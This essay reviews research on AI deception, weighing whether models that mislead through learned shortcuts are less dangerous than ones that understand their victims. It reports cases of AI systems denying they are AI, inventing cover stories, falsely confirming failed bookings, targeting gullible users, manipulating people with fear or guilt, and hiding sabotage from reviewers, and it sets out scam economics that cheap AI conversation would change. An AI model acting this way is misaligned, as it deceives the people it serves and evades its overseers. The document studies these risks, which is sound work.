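These experiments do not directly measure deception, because a change of opinion about tax policy is not a false belief. Quiz questions have right answers, so a quiz can show whether people were persuaded of something false. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive argued for a right or a wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, and quiz takers scored worse when it argued for wrong answers.

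The experiment shows that a model can give people false beliefs in conversation, but not how it does so. Moore and colleagues point out that a persuader in an open-ended task can succeed with memorised arguments, standard rhetoric or facts the listener has not heard before. Any of these could work without the persuader understanding the listener.

Long scams should be harder for a model with shallow understanding, because the victim has many chances to notice something wrong. In "pig butchering" scams, criminals build trust through weeks or months of conversation before they take the victim's money. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the public has lost at least $75 billion to such scams.

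Gilad Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could sustain this kind of conversation. Participants exchanged messages with two partners for a week, without knowing that one was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. The agent was instructed to hide this, so it denied being an AI when people asked and invented cover stories for its slips. Only one participant worked it out unaided. When the researchers revealed at the end that one partner was a chatbot, participants picked the right one in 20 of 22 cases.

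They had therefore seen enough to tell the two apart, but did not do so until someone gave them a reason to. Gressel says scam victims have the same clarity in hindsight. This fits truth-default theory well, but it fits the idea of a fixed shortcut less well because the agent adapted its cover stories to what people had noticed. The study was small, and a week is short compared with many real scams.

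Language models can fool experienced deceivers too. Spokoyny and colleagues built Chatterbox, a system that uses a language model to keep online scammers in long conversations so that researchers can study their methods. Scammers are looking for victims, so they have little reason to doubt someone who seems interested.

### Why a crude email can beat a clever one

A deceiver that can choose its targets needs even less understanding of people than one that can't. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, describes one way to choose them in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012). He asks why fraudsters keep telling a story that most people recognise as a scam. In one online collection, 51% of scam emails named Nigeria as the source of the promised money.

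The first email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply leads to a conversation that takes up the scammer's time. Many people who reply will become suspicious and back out before they pay. The scammer's expected profit is

R = N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × u × C)

where *N* is the number of people who could receive the email and *d* is the share of them who would eventually pay. The scammer starts a conversation with a share *t* of these future payers and a share *u* of everyone else. Each payer brings in *G*, and each wasted conversation costs *C*.

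An absurd email reduces both *t* and *u*, but *u* far more, because sceptical people delete it. The table shows an invented case with a million recipients, 100 of whom would eventually pay $2,000 each.

| First email | Future payers who reply | Others who reply | Profit if a wasted conversation costs $20 | Profit if it costs 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 80 | 20,000 | −$240,000 | $158,000 |
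| Crude | 40 | 500 | $70,000 | $79,950 |

If each wasted conversation costs the scammer $20, the polished email loses money even though it brings in twice as many victims. The crude email makes a profit because skeptical recipients don't reply, which spares the scammer some of the mindreading needed to work out who is credulous. Herley's argument models incentives and does not establish that scammers reason this way.

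The last column shows that the polished email becomes the better choice if a language model holds the conversations cheaply, because the scammer then loses little on people who back out. *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2023) predicted this kind of change, arguing that one scammer could run hundreds or thousands of cons at once and that a subtler, more flexible approach would catch people who would never believe the traditional story. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Criminals* (2026), OpenAI has reported that scammers use ChatGPT in romance fraud and to impersonate law firms.

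Herley's model also gives some support to the view that shallow social understanding makes AI deception less dangerous. When failures are expensive, a tactic's value falls faster than the share of people it works on. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker can profitably target 34% of potential victims if a single attack works on all of them. If they fall into 20 equal groups that each need a different attack, the figure drops to about 2%. A narrow shortcut would lose value in the same way, but this protection also weakens as conversations become cheaper.

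### Motivated, knowledgeable and forewarned targets

Simple tactics work less well on people who expect deception, care about the outcome or know the subject, but some of these defences are stronger than others.

A general warning that people may hear lies helps least. Levine reports that it makes people less trusting, but they still believe too much. They catch more lies but also reject more truths, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Stel and van Dijk report that people they had made distrustful became worse at judging both lies and truths. Levine doubts this result, which conflicts with hundreds of others.

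A specific reason for suspicion can make people believe a statement less, though a good enough story can overcome it. In an experiment described in *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, participants read written statements about sexual harassment. They generally believed a statement less when they learned of a possible motive to lie, but not when the statement was of high quality.

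Personal involvement protects people against weak arguments from an impressive source. The students who might have to take the exam were not persuaded by the commission's anecdotes. But they were the most strongly persuaded of all when the message contained statistics, which they could not check during the experiment. A model that invents convincing figures, as o3 did in some of its MindGames conversations, could therefore mislead people who are thinking carefully.

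The best defence is knowledge that the deceiver can't control. Levine argues that people detect lies much better when they can compare a statement with what they already know, consider the speaker's motives and check the facts. Expertise in lie detection, by contrast, made little difference in the studies that Bond and DePaulo reviewed. The developer who refused an AI agent's harmful code could examine the code itself and did not have to judge whether the agent seemed honest.

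Most people answering a stranger's message are not in that position, and a deceiver can look for those who are not. Bond and DePaulo observe that liars who can choose where to lie should go where people are most trusting.

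## Whether shortcuts improve under training and wear out with exposure

Developers retrain language models on people's reactions, which may make a deceptive tactic more effective, but people who repeatedly encounter the same tactic may learn to recognize it. Whether these tactics stay as brittle as they are today depends on both effects.

### Selection without a model of the victim

The cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Hosts throw out eggs that look wrong, so the eggs that survive tend to resemble the host's own. Females that hatch from these eggs lay similar ones, and over many generations the resemblance can become very close without any cuckoo needing to know what its host sees or believes.

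Harmless animals can come to resemble dangerous ones in the same way. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* mentions edible tiger moths whose warning clicks imitate those of species with chemical defences. Predators are more likely to leave a moth alone if its clicks match slightly better, so it has more offspring. The clicks work because of how predators respond to the other species, but nothing in the moth represents that response.

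An animal can also pick up a deceptive habit within its lifetime. *Catch me if you can* summarises a classification by the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell, which separates deception that an animal learns through reward from deception that it intends. Language models also learn through reward.

### From a rating to a changed model

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly as follows:

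1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. People choose the answer they prefer.
3. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and the language model will then agree more often. This can happen without either model representing why people like agreement.

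Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training has this effect. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user thinks even when it is wrong. For a small amount of training, the change in how often a model shows any given behaviour is approximately

change ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

Here *g* is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, *r* is the answer's reward, and *β* sets how strongly training favours high rewards. The covariance is taken over the model's answers before training. It equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in average reward between answers with and without the behaviour, where *p* is the share of answers that show it. A behaviour therefore spreads if it earns more reward on average than the alternative, whatever the reason. If the model never produces the behaviour (*p* = 0), training can't amplify it.

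Suppose that a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and that agreeing always earns one point more than correcting the user. Their exact formula, which also covers stronger training, gives these results:

| Strength of training (*β*) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 83% |

If correcting the user earned the extra point instead, the share would fall to 8% at *β* = 1. Choosing the best of several answers has a similar effect without retraining, and the persuasion reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues worked this way. A model that agrees 20% of the time will agree at least once in 93% of sets of 12 answers.

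A GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a product of this loop. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The company began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

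### The experiments of 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often the readers and students accepted wrong output on tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

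| Task | Source of the reward | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. On the reading task, they learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. On the programming task, the judges mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. Training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and the resulting programs often passed the judges' tests while failing harder ones. The programs were also harder to read, so the judges relied even more on testing. Training had fitted the programs to the judges' habit of using simple tests without giving the model any information about the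 judges.

The reading results are much weaker than they first seemed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the software had cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of questions were impossible to answer. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading experiments with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

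They did not repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the programming experiment, though they found that the software had also cut short about a third of the programming prompts. The original study therefore shows only that when neither the model nor its reward has access to the truth, training can favour arguments that also fool people who have access to it but little time. It does not show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

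Models can also be trained on ratings from users, who usually reveal more about themselves than paid raters do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users played by language models. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that only the model could see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when it mentioned the error.

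In another setting, users treated the model as a therapist and told it about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Some of them gave good ratings for encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. The model was given a short description of each user, which implied that the users who rewarded encouragement were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. It also learned to target them when the descriptions had no such hints.

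A shortcut could produce such targeting without insight into the victim, if the model linked one kind of description with encouragement and another with good advice. The model's written reasoning sometimes included mentions of manipulating users for their own benefit, but that is only suggestive evidence of intent. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which gave whatever kind of feedback their prompts called for.

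Adding ordinary safety training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. In the booking setting, the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

### What later studies add

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in 9 of 10 comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. The headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation in one model's social media posts, was an increase from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. In the other model's posts, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

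Real people also preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the original model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This shows that the effect of training on simulated approval can carry over to humans. But only 2.6% of that model's descriptions misrepresented the product, so their preference isn't good evidence that they were deceived.

Human approval may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Much of the behaviour came from earlier training on ordinary text and example answers.

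Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different kinds of sycophancy have different origins. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and more so if that person was a professor. But when the user merely objected to one of their answers, they mostly kept it. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than the model it came from.

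Whether training encourages sycophancy also depends on who rates the answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in one collection, while in another people preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Feedback from some groups would therefore reinforce sycophancy that feedback from others would discourage. Models can also adapt to a person without any training. Across 14 models, inserting a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

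These findings fit the covariance formula. Earlier training supplies the behaviour, and feedback increases or reduces it depending on what the raters reward.

### Which failures feedback repairs

Training is likely to repair a shortcut's common failures long before its rare ones, because feedback is most plentiful in the situations where people use a model most. Suppose a shortcut fails in two situations, one that makes up 1% of conversations and another that makes up one in a million. Ten million rated conversations would contain about 100,000 examples of the first failure and ten of the second. The reassuring argument depends on a shortcut's failures lasting, so it is weaker for the common ones.

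The shortcuts would then cover more situations, and the remaining failures would be in unusual encounters, such as the one with the auditor. So brittleness should protect people in rare situations for longer than people in ordinary ones. Models can also become more robust without feedback from users, as the gains from reasoning training on altered false-belief stories show.

This is an inference from how training works, since none of these experiments followed a particular social shortcut to see whether feedback repaired its failures. For feedback to repair a shortcut, its failures must also lower the reward, and the model must sometimes try something better. Developers can reward honesty too, and training may make a model more accurate where the reward can be checked against the truth, as in the corrected reading experiment.

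### When mimics become common

Success can also undermine a deceptive tactic. A predator that often eats harmless animals with warning colours has less reason to avoid those colours. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* explains that mimicry therefore works less well as mimics become more common relative to the species they imitate. *Does spatial variation in predation pressure modulate selection for aposematism?* reports counts of 1,405 butterflies from unpalatable species and 61 of their mimics. This fits the idea that mimics have to stay rare, although they could be rare for other reasons.

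How common a false signal can become depends on the cost of each mistake, as *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls in Wild Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* points out. Let *d* be the share of signals that are false, *L* the loss from ignoring a real one and *C* the cost of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile as long as (1 − *d*)*L* is greater than *dC*, which means

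d < L / (L + C)

For example, if ignoring a real fraud alert from a bank costs $900 and responding to a fake one costs $100, responding has the lower expected cost until 90% of alerts are fake. If the costs are reversed, that threshold drops to 10%.

People also become less discriminating when a mistake would hurt more. In *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, Pike and Burman (2023) had people tell artificial "prey" apart from similar patterns to be avoided. Attacking the wrong pattern brought either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration. The results supported the prediction that cruder mimics can survive when mistakes hurt more. A frightening message may likewise keep working even when it is common and crude.

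### Warnings, disclosure and repeated exposure

General warnings about lying help little, but a warning about a specific tactic might do better. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic but didn't know how often it was. They reasoned perfectly from its replies and, on average, learned how sycophantic it was. They quickly became sceptical of a very sycophantic chatbot, but a less obviously sycophantic one could still lead some of them into confident false beliefs. This shows that a warning may not be enough, but the simulation didn't measure how much a warning helps real people.

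Disclosing that the speaker is an AI should help most when the deception depends on hiding that fact. A romance scam might fail if the AI were disclosed, since participants in Gressel's week-long experiment nearly always picked out the AI once they knew there was one. But people who use ChatGPT already know it is an AI, and those who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o still seemed to like it. This is weak evidence about disclosure, because there was no comparison group that believed it was talking to a person.

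Experience with a tactic does not guarantee that people will notice it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on problems with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Only seven noticed a difference and described it in terms related to sycophancy. Twelve of the 24 said they had seen chatbots in everyday life contradict themselves to agree with them, but only four of those twelve noticed and described the difference in this way. One participant did worse with the more sycophantic chatbot and blamed their own questions. The study was small and did not follow people over time, so it cannot show whether they would eventually have learned to notice sycophancy.

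Noticing the tactic may not protect people from it either. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who calls AI sycophancy manipulative and harmful but says that lonely people come to accept it.

### Which side learns faster

Whether a tactic improves or wears out depends on how quickly each side gets feedback, and on whether victims discover that they were deceived. Developers can get feedback within hours. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, says it can use people's reactions to train and release a new version of its model every five hours. For its code-completion model, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. The same method could be used to train a model on which messages people believe, instead of which code they accept. Few developers retrain this often, and a scammer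 who uses someone else's model may not be able to retrain it at all.

Each new version of a model can draw on reactions from all its users, whereas a person learns mainly from their own experience and what others report. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* argues that animals rarely deceive their own species because its members become better at detecting deception, but that this pressure is weaker when they deceive animals they seldom meet. Similarly, a model may use a tactic millions of times while each victim meets it only once or twice.

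Victims also have to discover that they were deceived. If people discover each deception with a probability of 50%, almost everyone will have discovered at least one after ten deceptions. If the probability is 5%, only 40% will. Cuckoo hosts can evolve better defences without any bird realising it was deceived, because hosts that accept cuckoo eggs leave fewer offspring. That process is too slow for people who need to learn within months, so they have to discover the deception themselves.

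Discovery also affects training, because users who catch a lie can rate it badly. Users' reactions to the flattering GPT-4o helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days. But such ratings also favour tactics that nobody catches. In the booking experiment, a customer who believed the model's lie would have found out at the airport at the latest, while one the model had talked out of travelling might never have learned that the booking had failed.

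## Whether shortcut-based deception is harder to predict

Retraining changes which tactics a model uses and where they work, so anyone guarding against deception has to keep predicting whether a model will try to deceive someone, whether the attempt will succeed, and how it will fail if it doesn't. A model's reliance on shortcuts affects each of these predictions differently.

### Attempt, success and failure

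Suppose a company trains its customer-service model on customers' ratings. Angry customers give better ratings when they hear that a refund is coming, so the model learns to tell them this whether or not it is true. When no refund is coming, the statement is functional deception, and the customer's anger is the cue for it.

If anger triggers the model's false promise of a refund, anyone who knows this can predict which people the model will lie to. Someone who instead considers what the company or the model stands to gain will predict badly, because the model also promises refunds to people who are angry about something else and never asked for money. Considering gains would help predict the lies of an intentional deceiver.

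Success also depends on the customer. Few people have a reason to doubt a company's own assistant, so the share who believe it may stay fairly steady over thousands of conversations. Predicting whether a particular customer will believe it is harder, because that depends on what the customer knows. For example, they may have just read a letter refusing the refund.

How the model will fail is hardest to foresee for someone who assumes that it understands people. A deceiver that understood the customer well would fail mainly when it lacked information, such as the existence of the letter. A model that relies on a shortcut can fail even when the customer has quoted the letter in full. But these failures are also very regular. Once Ullman worked out that GPT-3.5 followed the label on Sam's bag, he could usually predict the exact wrong word.

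### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a set of forecasts was from what happened:

B = (1/n) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here *n* is the number of cases, *fᵢ* is the forecast probability that the deception succeeds in case *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose a shortcut always succeeds in half of all situations and never in the rest. An observer who knows the cue that separates the two kinds of situation forecasts 100% or 0%, is always right and scores 0. Without knowing the cue, the best an observer can do is forecast 50% every time, which is always off by 0.5 and scores 0.5² = 0.25. The table adds two other observers.

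| Observer | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the cue | 100% or 0% | 0 |
| Reads the cue correctly four times in five | 80% or 20% | 0.16 |
| Knows only the average | 50% | 0.25 |
| Has seen only successes and expects more | 90% | 0.41 |

The shortcut is the same in every row, so the differences come only from what the observer knows. The last observer does worse than one who admits to knowing only the average.

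Some unpredictability does not shrink with study. If *p* is the overall success rate and *q* is the success rate in a given situation, then

p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The left side is the best possible score for someone who knows only the average success rate. The average of *q*(1 − *q*) is the best possible score for someone who knows the success rate in every situation. For the shortcut, *q* is always 0 or 1, so this term is zero and study can bring the score down from 0.25 to 0. If a deceiver's success were a coin toss in every situation, *q* would always be 0.5 and nobody could score better than 0.25.

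Real models fall somewhere in between. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks has the same accuracy as one that fails randomly at the same rate. They ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each task in a set of research and customer-service tasks. Models that could do a task often failed on some of the five runs, even with deliberate randomness switched off where the settings allowed. The researchers' measure of consistency is the average of (2*q* − 1)², which equals 1 − 4*q*(1 − *q*). At a consistency of 0.6, therefore, even a fully informed observer could not score below 0.1.

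A good Brier score is not evidence of safety. If a deceiver succeeds 90% of the time in every situation, an observer who knows only that rate gets a score of 0.09. This deceiver is easier to forecast than the unfamiliar shortcut, but it deceives nearly twice as many people.

### Where people expect models to fail

Two studies from 2024 found that models often failed where people did not expect them to. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. The study collected 18,972 such examples across 79 tasks.

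People changed their minds in consistent ways. A small language model trained on the earlier responses predicted when they would do so with an AUC of 0.81. This means that if we pick one random case where someone changed their mind and one where someone did not, there is an 81% chance that the model gave the first a higher probability of change. Guessing would score 0.5.

The researchers then used these predictions to compare people's expectations with the performance of eight models. For users who would rely on a model if they were at least 50% confident in it, expectations matched GPT-4's performance best. For users who required 99% confidence because mistakes mattered more, expectations matched GPT-4's performance worst. The differences at that level were small (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1), but they show how a more capable model can mislead its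 users. If one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus, people will probably trust the second model with all of mathematics and so get more wrong answers from it.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and text reformatting in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. The harder a question seemed to people, the more often the models got it wrong, so human judgement was a useful guide to their errors on average. But the models also made mistakes on very easy questions. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail at 3,913 + 92. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions.

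Those models are now old, and newer findings are mixed. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of word puzzles, found that 83% of people spotted the word "loll" while the models missed it 98% of the time. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of models that grade short written answers, found that how closely human graders agreed on a question did not reliably predict how well the models graded it. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding an irrelevant cue to graduate economics problems lowered the share of correct answers by about 13 percentage points, and the drop was largest on problems the models rated as easy.

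On the other hand, models in *SciPredict* (2026) were better at predicting the results of scientific experiments when human experts had judged the prediction easier. The experts' ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own confidence. But most models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) predicted better than chance which coding tasks they would solve, though all the models were overconfident.

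These studies all used tasks with right answers, so they are only indirect evidence about deception. The pattern probably carries over to social shortcuts, because models also failed on altered false-belief stories that people find easy. If it does, it would be a problem for criminals as well as their victims. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is reliable. Fraudsters would have this difficulty too, but they can send thousands of messages at little cost and see which ones work.

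### How much study helps

Researchers can also find out where a model is reliable. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge each demanded. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple program to predict from these ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly.

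The forecasts had an average AUC of 0.84 on questions similar to those used in training, 0.81 on new kinds of task and 0.75 on new benchmarks. An observer who knew only a model's average score would get 0.5, because they would give the same forecast for every question. Much of these models' apparent unpredictability therefore came from not knowing what each question demanded.

The method has not yet been shown to forecast deception. Only about 300 of the questions tested understanding of other minds, and on new benchmarks the forecasts became less accurate mainly for reasoning models, which are the more capable ones. The method also predicts what a model can do, not what it will try to do. *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's authors, describes extending it to models' propensities as future work. For now, the method is more useful for forecasting whether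 a deception would succeed than whether a model will attempt one.

### Manipulative tactics and their effects

Predicting whether a deception will succeed also requires knowing how its victims will react. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) examined this in nine studies for Google DeepMind. The 10,101 participants, from the UK, the US and India, gave their view on a question about public policy, finance or health, using a scale from 0 to 100. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side.

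The model's hidden goal was to win people over to one side. In one version, the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In the other, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. After the conversation, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus. The petitions, charities, funds and health supplements were all fictitious.

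The table shows results for the conversations about public policy, the only ones in which the researchers counted manipulative tactics. A view was "strengthened" if it moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the side the person already favoured, and "reversed" if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards supported.

| Public policy | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
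|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative tactic | n/a | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| View strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| View reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics more than three times as often, but no outcome differed significantly between the two versions. People were less likely to change their views or act on them when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their views when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations may not be causal. The model may, for example, have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

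A language model did the counting, and it agreed with experts on 95% of clear cases but with other human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, although the same model judged both versions.

The instruction to manipulate made more difference in the other two areas. In finance it strengthened more people's views, and in health it strengthened more people's views and reversed more as well. The next table shows how often people's views became stronger.

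| View strengthened | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version not instructed to manipulate did worse than the cards. That ranking depends heavily on the cards, which worked poorly in finance and very well in health, perhaps because the health cards looked like reviews from other users. The share of people whose views the model strengthened varied much less between areas.

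Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. On health and public policy, Indian participants' views became stronger less often, but they were more willing to act on them, so predicting their behaviour from their change of view would have given the wrong answer.

This study shows that attempts and success need separate forecasts, and that a forecast from one country or subject may fail in another. Models' results also varied across settings in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. These findings don't show that shortcuts caused these differences. Akbulut and colleagues did not examine how Gemini chose its arguments, and a person with excellent social understanding would probably also succeed more in some countries than in others.

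### A deceiver that adapts to its observer

A capable mindreader may be harder to predict than a model that relies on any shortcut, because it can work out what its observers expect and do something else. Suppose a company's reviewers have time to read either a model's emails or its code, but not both. Once they learn that the model always hides sabotage in its code, they will catch it every time. But a model that can anticipate which one they will read will hide its sabotage in the other.

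The reviewers can prevent this by choosing at random, which catches half of the attempts. If the model also chooses at random, the reviewers' forecasts of which channel it will use cannot beat a Brier score of 0.25, however long they study it. But if the model finds a better hiding place and succeeds 95% of the time, an observer who knows this rate can forecast its success with a Brier score of about 0.05 without knowing anything about its methods.

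| What the observer forecasts | Fixed shortcut | Adaptive mindreader |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it will attempt deception | When the cue appears, even if there is nothing to gain | When deception serves its goal and it expects to get away with it |
| Whether it will succeed | Only where the shortcut works | In most situations |
| How it will fail | In the same way each time | Rarely, and differently once someone has caught it |

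There is some evidence that current models can adapt like this. GPT-5 stayed one step ahead of its opponents in rock-paper-scissors, and the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests tried to make its past activity look innocent when someone challenged it. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were often less consistent from one run to the next than smaller ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. If so, their methods of deception would also be harder to anticipate, but the study tested ordinary tasks and did not look for deception.

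Deception based on a fixed shortcut is therefore easier to predict for an observer who can study the model at length. This supports the view that shallow understanding makes deception less dangerous, but the advantage shrinks as training changes the shortcut. Suppose an observer who knew the old cue keeps making forecasts of 100% or 0% after retraining has reversed the outcome in some situations. The observer's Brier score then equals the share of situations that have changed. If more than a quarter have changed, forecasting 50% every time would give a better score.

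The advantage is also of little use to victims, who may meet a tactic only once or twice.

### Failures that expose a deception and failures that do harm

The argument that shallow social understanding makes deception less dangerous depends on failures protecting people. They do when they expose the deception, as when a customer checks their account, sees that no refund is due and stops believing the assistant. But a deception can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Another customer may believe the promise and give the model a good rating, then spend the money and go overdrawn, a loss that served nobody's purpose.

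People do not reliably catch such mistakes. In a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, participants checking models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, even on questions they recognised as difficult. They were reliable only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. People have no such simple way to check advice about a medicine or a debt.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how much harm this does, and multiply the two to get the risk:

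risk = probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

They leave this out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. In their customer-service tests, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity.

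The same calculation applies to failed deceptions. Suppose the refund lie goes wrong with 100 customers. Ninety notice immediately and lose nothing, while ten go overdrawn and lose $200 each. These failures cost customers $2,000 in total, even though nine in ten expose the lie.

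## What capability evaluations miss

Developers want to know whether a model can deceive people before it has a chance to do so. They often rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. If deception required a good understanding of people's beliefs, developers could test a model on false-belief stories and treat a low score as a sign of safety.

### The inability argument

An inability argument infers that a model is safe in some respect because tests show it lacks an ability the harm would require. For deception, it runs as follows:

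1. To deceive people, a model has to be able to work out what they believe.
2. A model that could do this would pass a mindreading test.
3. This model failed the test.
4. So it cannot deceive people.

Showing that a model lacks a skill can rule out a danger that depends on that skill. For example, a model that cannot write a working program cannot write a working computer virus, because a virus is a program. Deception is less closely connected to mindreading than viruses are to programming.

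Aoshima and Akiyama argued from low mindreading scores that 11 small open models lacked the abilities needed for scheming. One of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave the right answer an average probability of 0.22 on a set of questions like the one about the mouldy crisps, where guessing would give 0.5. Yet when Williams and colleagues trained this model on simulated users' ratings, it learned to tell them that a failed booking had succeeded. The similar Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.31 on the same questions, but in the political persuasion experiments of 2025, a version of Llama-3.1-8B moved real people's opinions by about nine points when a reward model chose its replies.

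These cases show that a model can fail a mindreading test and still mislead simulated users or persuade real people. They do not refute the claim about scheming, because scheming is more demanding than giving a false booking confirmation.

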